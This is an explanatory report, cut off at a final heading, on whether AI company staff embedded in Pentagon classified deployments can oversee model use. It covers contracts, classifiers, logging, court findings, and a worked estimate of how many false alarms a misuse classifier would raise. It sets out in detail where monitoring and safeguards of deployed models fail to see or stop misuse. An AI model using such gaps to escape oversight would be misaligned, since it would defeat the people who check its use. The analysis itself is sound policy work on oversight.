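# Can AI company staff placed inside government deployments oversee how the models are used?

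## What does it mean to place AI company staff inside a government deployment?

Embedded vendor staff are employees of an AI company who stay on its payroll while working inside a government customer's deployment of its product. Software firms have long used this arrangement to get difficult products working. It became a public issue in the United States in February 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, agreed to run its models on the classified networks of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025). In its announcement of the deal, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI offered its security-cleared staff as one of several assurances that the military would not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The same staff would therefore help the military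 use the models and help make sure it did not misuse them.

### Who the staff are

Most of these staff are forward-deployed engineers, who work for the vendor alongside a customer to install, adapt and support a product. Palantir, a data-analysis company with large military contracts, made the role well known. Fore (2026) reports in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta now all hire for it, because a model is of little use to an organisation until someone connects it to the organisation's data, older systems and working habits.

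OpenAI's job advert *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* gives a fair idea of the work. OpenAI employs the engineer, pays $145,800 to $280,000 plus equity, and expects three days a week in the office and travel for up to half the time, some of it to customers' sites. It looks for people who already hold a top-secret clearance, an official finding that a person may be trusted with information at that level. The engineer talks problems through with officials, writes prototypes, turns them into stable services, and sends notes from the field to the company's research and product teams. None of the eleven listed duties is to check whether the customer's use stays within the law, the contract or OpenAI's own rules, but two could help with that. The engineer must deliver "observable" systems, meaning systems that keep records of their own running, and the field notes are a way to pass information back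 to the company.

OpenAI's *Strategic Delivery Lead, Intelligence Community* describes the job of the manager above the engineers. This manager has something like an oversight duty, which is to work with the customer's privacy and civil-liberties officials on human oversight and continued monitoring. That duty fits awkwardly with the rest of the job, because the manager is also responsible for contract milestones, and OpenAI's measures of success include analyst time saved and workflow adoption.

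OpenAI has published much less about the cleared safety and alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as their developers intend. It said they would be "in the loop" and help improve the systems over time, but it did not define "in the loop." The phrase could mean reading suspicious requests every day or giving advice a few times a year from an office in San Francisco.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) quotes a contract amendment that allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations in a region or for a function such as transport). *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) gives the best public account of technical work in such a place. During the war with Iran, US Transportation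 Command moved data scientists from another building onto the floor of its operations centre. Officers brought them problems, and they had 24 hours to produce a first working tool. In two weeks they made about 33, including one that summarised incoming State Department cables. They could watch troop movements and attacks on the same screens as the officers. But they came from the command's own analysis centre, whereas a vendor's engineer would be there by invitation and would see what the command chose to show.

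### How a model reaches a military user

Two links usually separate the company that trains a model from the person who uses it. A platform partner hosts the model for the government, and the platform runs on a government network. Anthropic's Claude is the best-documented case. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, traces its arrival on classified networks to a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and the cloud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a suit Anthropic brought against the Pentagon, the cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new version before use, while Anthropic only supplied the model and responded to feedback. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that,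 at the user end, Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

German follows a single question through such a system. An analyst who works on Iraq asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The platform searches a library of classified reports that she has permission to read, passes the relevant details to a commercial model on secure servers, and returns the model's answer to her. A search about China would find nothing, because her library has no reports on China. Many such systems then erase the question and the answer, which keeps secrets out of later training, but nobody can then read what she asked unless the platform keeps a separate log.

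The model may be a small part of the deployed system. Albergotti writes, based on conversations with people at Palantir, that the language model usually makes up 10 to 20 percent of a custom application. An engineer from the model's vendor could know the model thoroughly and still know little about what the rest of the application does with its output.

The suppliers have since changed. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models after a dispute over limits on use, and that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were running in Maven, Palantir's military data platform.

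How closely a vendor can monitor its model depends on where the model is deployed. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot portal, is for unclassified work. Its models are approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive data that is neither public nor classified (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Among classified networks, those that hold secret data are Impact Level 6, and those above them, with the most closely guarded information, are semi-officially called Impact Level 7 (Breaking Defense, 2026, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*). In a classified cloud, a vendor may be able to run some of its own safeguards if the contract and the network allow it. An air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet or to the vendor's own systems, so the vendor hands over a finished model and cannot see how it is used.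 A classified cloud can be air-gapped too, and the two labels often describe the same machines. Where the vendor cannot monitor the model remotely, an employee on the inside may be its only way to see how the model is used, which is much of the case for sending one.

### What can limit a use

A vendor's employee is one of five possible safeguards against forbidden military uses of a model. The others are the model's training, classifiers, the usage policy and the contract.

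The vendor trains a model to decline certain requests. Consumer ChatGPT, for example, declines to rank targets for drone strikes. Government customers have reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a released contract document that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the document was a draft and that the signed contract does not contain the phrase.

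Classifiers are separate programs that score prompts or outputs for signs of forbidden use. Some can block a request, and others only record the score. Vendors call the full set of technical safeguards, including trained refusals, the safety stack. OpenAI says it will run and update its own classifiers in the Pentagon deployment. Anthropic had nothing comparable in Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national-security customers. A monitoring tool there recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not read them.

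A usage policy is the vendor's written list of what customers may not do. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's platform partners was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this a "purely contractual limit", since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Such a policy binds the customer only as far as the contract incorporates it. The contract also determines what the vendor may do about a breach, and OpenAI says it could terminate its contract in that case.

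Embedded staff are the last safeguard and depend on all the ones above. An embedded engineer will probably learn of a bad request more often from a log or a classifier's flag than by watching someone make it. The company can act on what she reports only where the contract or the technology provides a way to do so.

### A test in five steps

Staff can work as oversight only if five things happen in order. Suppose an analyst at a military headquarters has a tool for tracing foreign arms smugglers, built on a commercial model. The analyst loads a purchased file of phone locations from an American city and asks for the names of people who attended a protest. A vendor's engineer works in the building two days a week.

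1. See the use. The engineer has to learn of the request, from a log, a flag or a conversation. If this is one of her other three days and the log is closed to her, the matter ends here.
2. Recognise it as misuse. She has to know that the phones belong to people in the United States, that nobody with the power to do so has authorised the search, and that it falls outside the permitted uses. The words of the request may show none of this.
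3. Report it. She needs to tell someone who may lawfully hear it. Her manager at the company may lack access to the project. The analyst's supervisor has access, and may have ordered the search.
4. Have someone decide. A person with authority, perhaps a government lawyer or a company executive, has to rule the use out, and soon enough to matter.
5. Stop it. Someone has to close the analyst's account, block requests of that type or withdraw the model, and must have both the technical means and the right to do it.

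All five steps must succeed to stop a misuse, so moderate odds at each step produce poor odds overall. If each step independently had an 80 percent chance of success, about one misuse in three would be stopped (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The 80 percent figure is only illustrative, and the calculation leaves out deterrence. An analyst who thinks the engineer might be reading the log may never type the request.

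### Three kinds of misuse

Which step fails depends a good deal on who is doing the misusing.

The first case is a single user who acts against orders, such as the analyst using the smuggling tool to look up a former spouse. Everyone from the commander down would want to know, so an engineer who noticed could tell almost anyone and expect action. But noticing is difficult, because users of GenAI.mil alone generated tens of millions of prompts in five months, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Automatic logging and the customer's own audits are much better suited than a visiting engineer to finding one odd request among that many.

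Oversight gets harder when a unit stretches a permitted purpose. The analysts run the tool on the smugglers' American relatives, then on the relatives' acquaintances, and their supervisors regard this as thoroughness. No single request looks wrong, so a classifier that scores prompts one at a time has little evidence of misuse. A person who knows what the tool was for and watches its use change over several months would catch it, and the forward-deployed engineer who built it is better placed to do this than almost anyone. But she may have written the extensions herself at the unit's request, and the people she could most easily report to are the ones who requested them.

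The opposite problem arises when senior officials have authorised a programme and government lawyers have signed off on it. The programme may be in a compartment, a closed body of classified information that requires separate approval beyond a clearance. An engineer whom the officials let in might see everything. But nobody in the chain of command is likely to rule against a programme that its most senior officials have approved, so a decision to stop it would have to come from a court, Congress, or the vendor's own leadership.

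The Maduro raid is the closest public example of a vendor facing a use approved at that level, and no embedded engineer appears in it. According to Albergotti, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a Palantir executive at a routine check-in between the two firms, and the executive took this for disapproval and told the Pentagon, which led to a rupture between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic called the account false and said it had held only routine technical discussions with its partners.

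### Misuse by which yardstick

It is also unclear whether the raid involved any misuse of the model. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote in a memo about an unnamed operation, probably this one, that the vendor's terms clearly permitted the use. Anthropic did not claim a breach of its own policy either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats it as undisputed that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question. A critic could still say that the use broke the law, since many Democrats condemned the operation as lawless.

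Law, contracts and company policy also differ in what surveillance they prohibit. Amodei argued to the Pentagon that AI makes possible forms of surveillance of Americans that "existing law was not written to address". If he is right, a search through purchased location records could be lawful and still be something a company intends to prohibit when it names mass domestic surveillance as a red line, a use it says it will not allow. Contracts can prohibit some of these lawful uses. In March 2026, OpenAI announced added contract language that extends the ban on deliberate tracking of Americans to commercially acquired personal data. Under that clause, the protest search in the example above is a breach of contract whether or not it is legal, so the engineer could report it without first having to show that it violated surveillance law.

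The Pentagon prefers the law to be the only limit on how it uses AI models. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose. If a contract has that term and no other specific limits, breaching the contract is much the same as breaking the law, and government lawyers are the first to decide what the law allows. If an engineer then sees a use that her company has publicly ruled out but that those lawyers have approved, she can complain to her employer, but she has no violation to report to the government.

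## What have AI companies and the Pentagon agreed about embedded staff?

No clause published so far gives AI company staff the job of checking how the military uses a model, but only parts of the contracts are public. Those contracts determine what counts as a violation that an embedded engineer could report. OpenAI has quoted some of its classified agreement and paraphrased the rest. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents from the four main AI companies, many of them heavily redacted. Its partner in the lawsuit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, has posted them online.

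### The 2025 prototype contracts

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, for up to $200 million each, to build prototype tools. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) described the work as developing AI workflows for national-security missions. OpenAI received its award in June, slightly before the others, according to the procurement database HigherGov.

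HigherGov lists OpenAI's award as an "other transaction" agreement. This type of contract falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, which provides standard clauses and a procedure for disputes. Tillipman (2026), a procurement-law scholar, explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the two sides of an other transaction agreement have only the protections they negotiate. If OpenAI wanted its engineers to be able to read usage logs, it had to negotiate that in writing. As of March 2026, when Tillipman was writing, OpenAI had not said which type of contract covered its classified work. The released papers suggest it was an other transaction agreement, since the classified terms appear in an amendment to the 2025 prototype agreement.

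All four contracts contain an "information sharing" provision that lets the companies receive test datasets, plans for adopting AI, and briefings on military missions and threats. In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on their models, comment on its AI strategy and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through simulated crises. A briefing on arms smuggling, for example, would help an engineer recognise when an anti-smuggling tool is being used for something else. But the contracts offer the briefings to help companies develop and release technology, and do not entitle the companies to any account of what users later did with it. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

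The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products. Embedded staff would have a different conflict, because they would be reporting on their employer's customer.

OpenAI, Google and xAI signed the follow-up deal for classified networks, but Anthropic refused to sign without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its refusal led to litigation that was still going on in October, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026).

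### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026 and defended it in a post the next day. The post sorts the protections into deployment architecture, contract language and "AI expert involvement", and quotes the contract only under the second heading. The quoted text starts by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". Four limits follow:

- The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.
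- It may not take over other high-stakes decisions for which the same authorities require human approval.
- Intelligence work that touches private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the surveillance statutes and Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs intelligence agencies. "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information is out, "as consistent with these authorities".
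- Domestic law enforcement is out except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws permit it.

These contract limits are narrower than the red lines in the same post. OpenAI's red line on weapons prohibits any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems, but the contract's clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. If Pentagon policy stopped requiring human control for a certain drone, an OpenAI engineer who saw the model directing that drone would be witnessing a breach of the company's red line, but perhaps not of the contract.

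OpenAI replies that the agreement refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes to them would not loosen it. The quoted text gives a version date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. *All Lawful Use*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that contract law does not usually work this way and that the Pentagon can change many of the rules itself. Tillipman more cautiously says that outsiders cannot assess OpenAI's claim without the full agreement.

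Tech Policy Press asks why the Pentagon would accept from OpenAI the restrictions it had just rejected from Anthropic. Tillipman answers that the restrictions were different. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets.

OpenAI quotes no contract language on embedded staff. In its post, it promises engineers "helping the government" and safety researchers in the loop, and twice describes the presence of its personnel as "additional assurance", once about autonomous weapons and once about mass surveillance. OpenAI also makes a stronger claim, that it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, but it bases this claim on the deployment architecture, a cloud service on which it runs and updates its own classifiers. It does not say in the post that the engineers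 at a command would do any of this verification or see the results.

### The March additions

The February terms drew a backlash, much of it about data that the government can buy. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that no current law prohibits the government from using AI to analyse such data in bulk. On 2 March OpenAI announced two more clauses. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. The second extends the ban to deliberate tracking with purchased personal data.

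Tillipman worries most about the word "intentionally" in the new wording. The published text does not define domestic surveillance, so the two sides could disagree about a system that produces information on particular Americans as a by-product of some other task. When the unit runs its smuggling tool on the smugglers' American relatives, the engineer can see that the output includes many Americans. To call it a breach, she would also have to show that the unit meant to surveil Americans, and the unit will say it was looking for smugglers. A clause about outputs, such as one requiring a review whenever a search returns more than a few Americans, would be far easier for someone in her position to apply.

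OpenAI also said that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Neither of the two quoted clauses contains this assurance. It also covers only intelligence agencies, not intelligence work elsewhere in the military. The February clauses regulate "intelligence activities", and combatant commands have their own intelligence staffs. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, when it announced the exclusion. Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, used to run Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time. The contract does not contradict OpenAI's statement, because Cyber Command is a combatant command rather than an intelligence agency, but it shows how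 close the company's work can come to the NSA without breaching the exclusion.

It is hard to tell how firmly these additions bind the Pentagon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the surveillance language but had not signed it. The released amendment for classified networks dates from 27 February, before the additions existed. When The Intercept (2026) asked in March for the specific contract language, OpenAI sent links to earlier public statements by its chief executive, Sam Altman. In September, OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, but his statement did not mention purchased data or the NSA.

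### What the released papers add

A clause in the amendment of 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to embed with the military and help government employees set up and use the system. They "can be deployed" to combatant commands, service components (the parts of a command that come from one branch, such as the Army) and theatre components. This wording permits the placements, but nothing in the readable text requires a command to admit an engineer or to keep one it finds inconvenient.

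The same amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", and the government has blacked out all of it. The heading would fit terms that give OpenAI's cleared researchers access to logs and a person to call, but it would equally fit a description of how Pentagon officials supervise the model, with no role for the company. If any term gives embedded staff an oversight role, it is probably in this section, and releasing the text would do more to settle the question than anything else now in dispute.

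The Intercept found no such section in the papers it has received on Google and xAI. It is still waiting for the documents on those companies' classified deployments, so the papers it has don't show whether the companies' agreements lack one.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the papers show engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on surveillance and targeting systems, and that this casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. OpenAI replied that its tools refuse uses that cross its red lines. That reply addresses the model's behavior but not whether the engineers are there to watch for such uses. Under the readable clause, their only job is to help.

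### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

How often the model refuses also affects what the engineers would learn. P00003, a contract document that expanded OpenAI's 2025 deal, required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", among other work. It defines these as models for national-security use with "minimal refusal rates", the disputed phrase. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003.

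The Intercept had good reason to treat the document as final. It had requested executed contracts and excluded drafts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon then confirmed that this was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

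OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Evans said the company had "never agreed" to such language. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said only that the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI. The paper of 6 February shows that OpenAI agreed to P00003 but not which version of the text it agreed to, so it doesn't settle which account is right. A corrected document would, but there was still no public sign of one in early December 2026. The amendment of 27 February has the same heading on Mission Models, followed by a redacted passage.

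Although the draft was rejected, it is evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. Fewer refusals would make oversight harder for an embedded engineer, who is likely to learn of a refused request when the user complains to product support. If the model complies, the user has no reason to contact her. The vendor's own engineers would probably also have to do the work of reducing refusals, which would weaken a safeguard while they were supposed to be providing oversight.

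### The other classified agreements

On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced classified-network agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, xAI's parent SpaceX, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the start-up Reflection, and the cloud providers Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the stated purpose was "lawful operational use", which matches the any-lawful-use policy and does not mention any company's red lines. Public accounts of the other seven deals describe no oversight role for vendor staff. Staff roles could also differ widely between firms, since an employee of a cloud host might keep the servers running and know little about the model on them.

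The newer deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026). In July, Senator Warren's office pressed the Pentagon about misuse of the tools and about telling Congress and the public how it uses them (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026).

The number of suppliers matters too. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, according to Vincent. Buying from several suppliers is sensible, but it also means that when an engineer raises an awkward objection, both she and her manager will know that their company now has competitors on the same networks.

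### The public terms against the five-step test

Only OpenAI's terms are detailed enough for the test. The table shows the closest public text for each step and whether that text gives embedded staff the power they would need.

| Step | Closest public text | Power for embedded staff |
|---|---|---|
| See the use | OpenAI runs classifiers on a cloud deployment; engineers may work at commands | Silent. No readable clause lets them see prompts, outputs or logs |
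| Recognise it as misuse | The quoted limits; mission briefings under the 2025 contract | Partial. They have a yardstick and some context, but the Pentagon interprets the yardstick |
| Report it | A planned working group of AI companies, cloud providers and officials | Silent on individual incidents |
| Have someone decide | Use "for all lawful purposes" | Silent on staff. Altman has told employees that they do not make operational decisions |
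| Stop it | OpenAI's control of the safety stack; its claim that it could terminate for breach | Given to the company. Silent on staff |

The working group is a weak substitute for a reporting channel. OpenAI describes it as a forum for dialogue on new AI capabilities, privacy and national security, with company leaders as members. An engineer worried about one unit's searches would need to be able to report the concern that week, to someone they knew had the right clearance.

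Altman's comments on the fourth step are blunter than the contract's wording. According to Tillipman, he told employees at a staff meeting in early March, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. The engineer can still say that the model is unreliable at identifying people from phone records, and officers may well act on that. But if the model is good at it and she objects because the people are American protesters, she is outside the role Altman described, unless she can present the search as a breach of contract.

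OpenAI's terms are strongest at the fifth step, but they may also conflict with each other there. Tillipman points out that a classifier can block a request as it is made, whereas termination withdraws the whole system after the misuse has happened. But she also asks which term would prevail if the safety stack blocked something lawful. In his January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models free of usage-policy constraints on lawful military applications, which suggests the Pentagon would want the lawful use to go ahead. In a separate paper, Tillipman (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's control of the cloud and the safety stack might in practice restrict the military more than the contractual bans Anthropic had sought. Whoever writes and updates the blocking rules at OpenAI holds that control. An engineer at a command could use it only by persuading those colleagues to act, and the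 readable terms neither give her a way to reach them from a classified site nor require them to respond.

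## How much can a vendor see of its model's use on a classified network?

On classified networks, Anthropic could not read Claude Gov's risk scores or the prompts that military users sent. Both facts came out in its lawsuits against the Pentagon, so Claude is the only classified deployment for which outsiders can say with some confidence what the vendor sees. OpenAI says it has arranged to see far more. In either case, how well an embedded engineer can oversee the model's use depends on which records the system keeps and whether she is allowed to open them.

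### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose the analyst who wants protesters' names uses a tool that runs on Claude through a platform such as Maven. Her request can leave records at five points.

1. She logs on. Military networks ordinarily record who used them and when, and the headquarters' own security staff hold that record. It places her at her desk but contains nothing about the protest.
2. The platform builds the prompt. It adds standing instructions and passages from the files she has permission to read, and the result is the fullest record of her request. If the platform saves this text, the platform partner stores it for the Pentagon, which decides who may read it. German reports that many such systems erase it instead.
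3. The cloud host passes the prompt to the model. The host can log the time, the length and the application that sent it, which helps its engineers manage the servers. They can do that job without keeping any of the text.
4. Claude Gov's monitoring tool scores the prompt for risk and records the score. Anthropic cannot read it, which leaves the Pentagon and the contractors that run the system. Unless one of them checks the scores, a high one has no effect.
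5. The model answers. Using a deployed copy of Claude does not change it, so the search leaves no trace in the model for Anthropic to find later. The analyst copies the names into a report, and from then on the evidence is in her unit's files and with anyone who receives the report.

Anthropic gets neither the text nor the risk scores. It hears only what the Pentagon and its partners choose to pass on, such as a complaint that the model misreads location files. Searches that work don't prompt complaints. The platform's log and the list of risk scores would be the most useful records for an Anthropic engineer on site, but to read either, she would need an account on systems that Anthropic does not control.

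### What the court found

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the main facts as undisputed in its order of 27 August 2026. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had a scoring tool that could not intervene or change how the model behaved. Apart from the model's training, the only other safeguard was a purely contractual usage policy, and Anthropic could not directly see whether the Pentagon was following it.

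Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case in Washington, quotes sworn company statements that Anthropic has no "ongoing access" to a model once it is supporting operations and cannot operate or read "classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". In practice, it can influence military use only before deployment. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business, swore that its staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to change or disable a running model. According to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), he added that updates need approval from both the government and the cloud host, Amazon Web Services.

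Anthropic had a motive to say it could not see how its model was used. The Pentagon had called it a potential saboteur, and a company with no access to a system would find it hard to sabotage. But the Pentagon had the opposite motive and controls the networks, so it was well placed to produce a counterexample. On 17 March 2026 Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in a declaration that it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, left that out and discussed only the risk in model updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". Anthropic's account is probably right, because the Pentagon had the most to gain from finding a back door and had stopped arguing that there was one.

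The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, ruled against Anthropic in the parallel case in September 2026 (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. This reasoning, too, did not rely on a back door, and training a new version does not let the company see what anyone did with the version already in use.

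In the Washington case, Michael listed ways Anthropic might still affect Claude after delivery, and his declaration mentioned "cleared Anthropic engineers" with access to a deployed model. Anthropic replied that any such engineers would get access only from the Pentagon, "solely to do the Department's bidding", and under its oversight. OpenAI had publicly described the same kind of employee as an additional assurance against misuse by the Pentagon. Anthropic was defending itself against a charge of sabotage and OpenAI was defending a contract, so each had a reason to describe the role as it did. Still, Anthropic's version fits the readable contract terms better. Anthropic also had top-secret clearances for its facilities and personnel and still could not see the prompts, so a clearance alone does not let a company see how its model is used.

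### The strike on Minab

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab, Iran, because the company lacked access. He said "we don't know exactly how these models were used" (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*).

Amodei also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. It is hard to see how he could know this. Anthropic's ban covered lethal autonomous warfare, so whether anyone had breached it depended on what officers did with the model's output, and Anthropic could not see the output or how officers used it. Amodei did hedge, saying he thought the principle "was obeyed here". He was trusting the customer to have followed its own rule, which may well have been reasonable, but Anthropic had not verified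 that it did.

An engineer in the operations centre might have been able to say whether the targeting tool was using Claude that day, but nobody could have followed the targeting decisions by watching. US Central Command was using Maven, with Claude and other AI tools inside it, to help generate what it calls points of interest and to speed up its operations. It struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 by 6 April. To learn whether Claude had put the school on a list, the engineer would have needed the platform's log for that target. Even the log might not show whether an officer had then checked the suggestion properly. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of military AI, warned in the same article that human approval at such speeds could become little more than a "rubber stamp".

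The Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike by June and was still investigating. Four months after the strike, Amnesty International USA complained that the public had learned nothing more about any use of AI in the targeting, and that Amodei had been quick to shift blame to an unnamed human in the military. The lack of information follows from how the deployment worked. The Pentagon and its contractors held any records that could show whether and how AI was used in the targeting, and the company that made the model had none to publish.

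### What OpenAI says it can verify

If OpenAI can verify its red lines by running and updating its own classifiers, as it says, it has what Anthropic lacked.

The evidence so far consists of OpenAI's own statements. In its post on the agreement, OpenAI makes the claim in the future tense and does not say who reads the classifiers' output, whether that output can leave the classified network, or how often the classifiers miss something. The blacked-out section on system oversight in the papers The Intercept obtained might contain the answers. The Information published a contrary view, in what it said was a memo from Amodei to his staff calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Amodei was writing about a rival on the day it took over work his company had lost, and in the passages in the court record, he cites no inside knowledge of the deployment.

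Claude Gov ran with a safeguard whose results Anthropic could not read. OpenAI might similarly be able to run and update classifiers on a classified cloud while only Pentagon staff see the scores. It may also need approval for updates, as Anthropic did from the government and the cloud host. ChatGPT now runs inside Maven, where a classifier attached to the model would score the text that Palantir's platform sends, but not the rest of what the analyst has on her screen.

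A vendor can verify some things without reading any prompts, including where its model runs. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only deployment rules out. The argument is weaker for a system in which a model in the cloud picks targets and sends them to a drone by radio, but cloud-only deployment does exclude weapons that carry the model on board. It doesn't prevent surveillance, since a search through phone records can run in a cloud. OpenAI seems to recognise this, because it lists cloud-only deployment among its reasons for confidence about autonomous weapons but not in its matching answer on mass surveillance. Its technical protections against mass surveillance are therefore limited to the model's refusals and the classifiers.

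### How much misuse reviewers would find

Suppose a vendor did get full access to the flags. An invented example gives a sense of what its staff would find. Users send 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 10 are misuse. A classifier catches 80 percent of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else. That produces about 1,008 flags a day:

- 8 real cases (80 percent of 10);
- about 1,000 false alarms (0.1 percent of 999,990).

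Innocent prompts are so much more common than misuse that even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. If a network handles about a million prompts a day and 10 of them are misuse, a classifier that flags 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags one innocent prompt in a thousand will raise about 1,000 false alarms, or 125 for every real case it flags. Five reviewers who spend three minutes on each flag can clear 800 in an eight-hour day. That is about four-fifths of the flags, so they would see about 6 of the 10 real cases.

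The volume is invented, but a real deployment could plausibly reach it. GenAI.mil received tens of millions of prompts in five months, which is probably a few hundred thousand a day, and Vincent reports that the Pentagon planned the portal for more than 3 million people. Automated agents would raise the number, since one task can generate dozens of prompts.

Without the classifier, the same five reviewers would find very little misuse. If they read 800 prompts at random each day, they would expect to find one case about every 125 days, during which 1,250 would have occurred. The classifier lets them find about 800 times as many cases per hour of reading. Some random reading is still worth doing, because it can turn up kinds of misuse that the classifier misses, but it takes a long time to show that there is no misuse. Even with 10 misuses a day, the reviewers would have about a one in twenty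 chance of reading at random for a whole year and finding none. A vendor that wants to verify that nobody misuses the model, and not just catch some of those who do, needs either far more reading than this or a classifier whose miss rate it has measured on realistic military prompts.

If the engineer who is in the building two days a week replaced the team and spent both days only reading flags, she would clear 320 of the week's 7,056 and see two or three of the 70 real cases. The real number would be lower because her job is to build software.

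The result depends most on the false-alarm rate. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent prompts, reviewers would face about 10,000 flags a day, with fewer than one real case among them. A rate that high could easily occur on a military network. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that national-security agencies used Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, and Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations. Requests about intercepts, targets and malicious code would stand out in commercial traffic but are routine for these users. A vendor would have to tune its classifiers on examples of that work, the best of which are classified.

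Automatic blocking would stop 8 of the 10 misuses without reviewers. It would also refuse about 1,000 legitimate requests a day from users whose leaders have already complained about refusals.

### When reviewers see only part of the traffic

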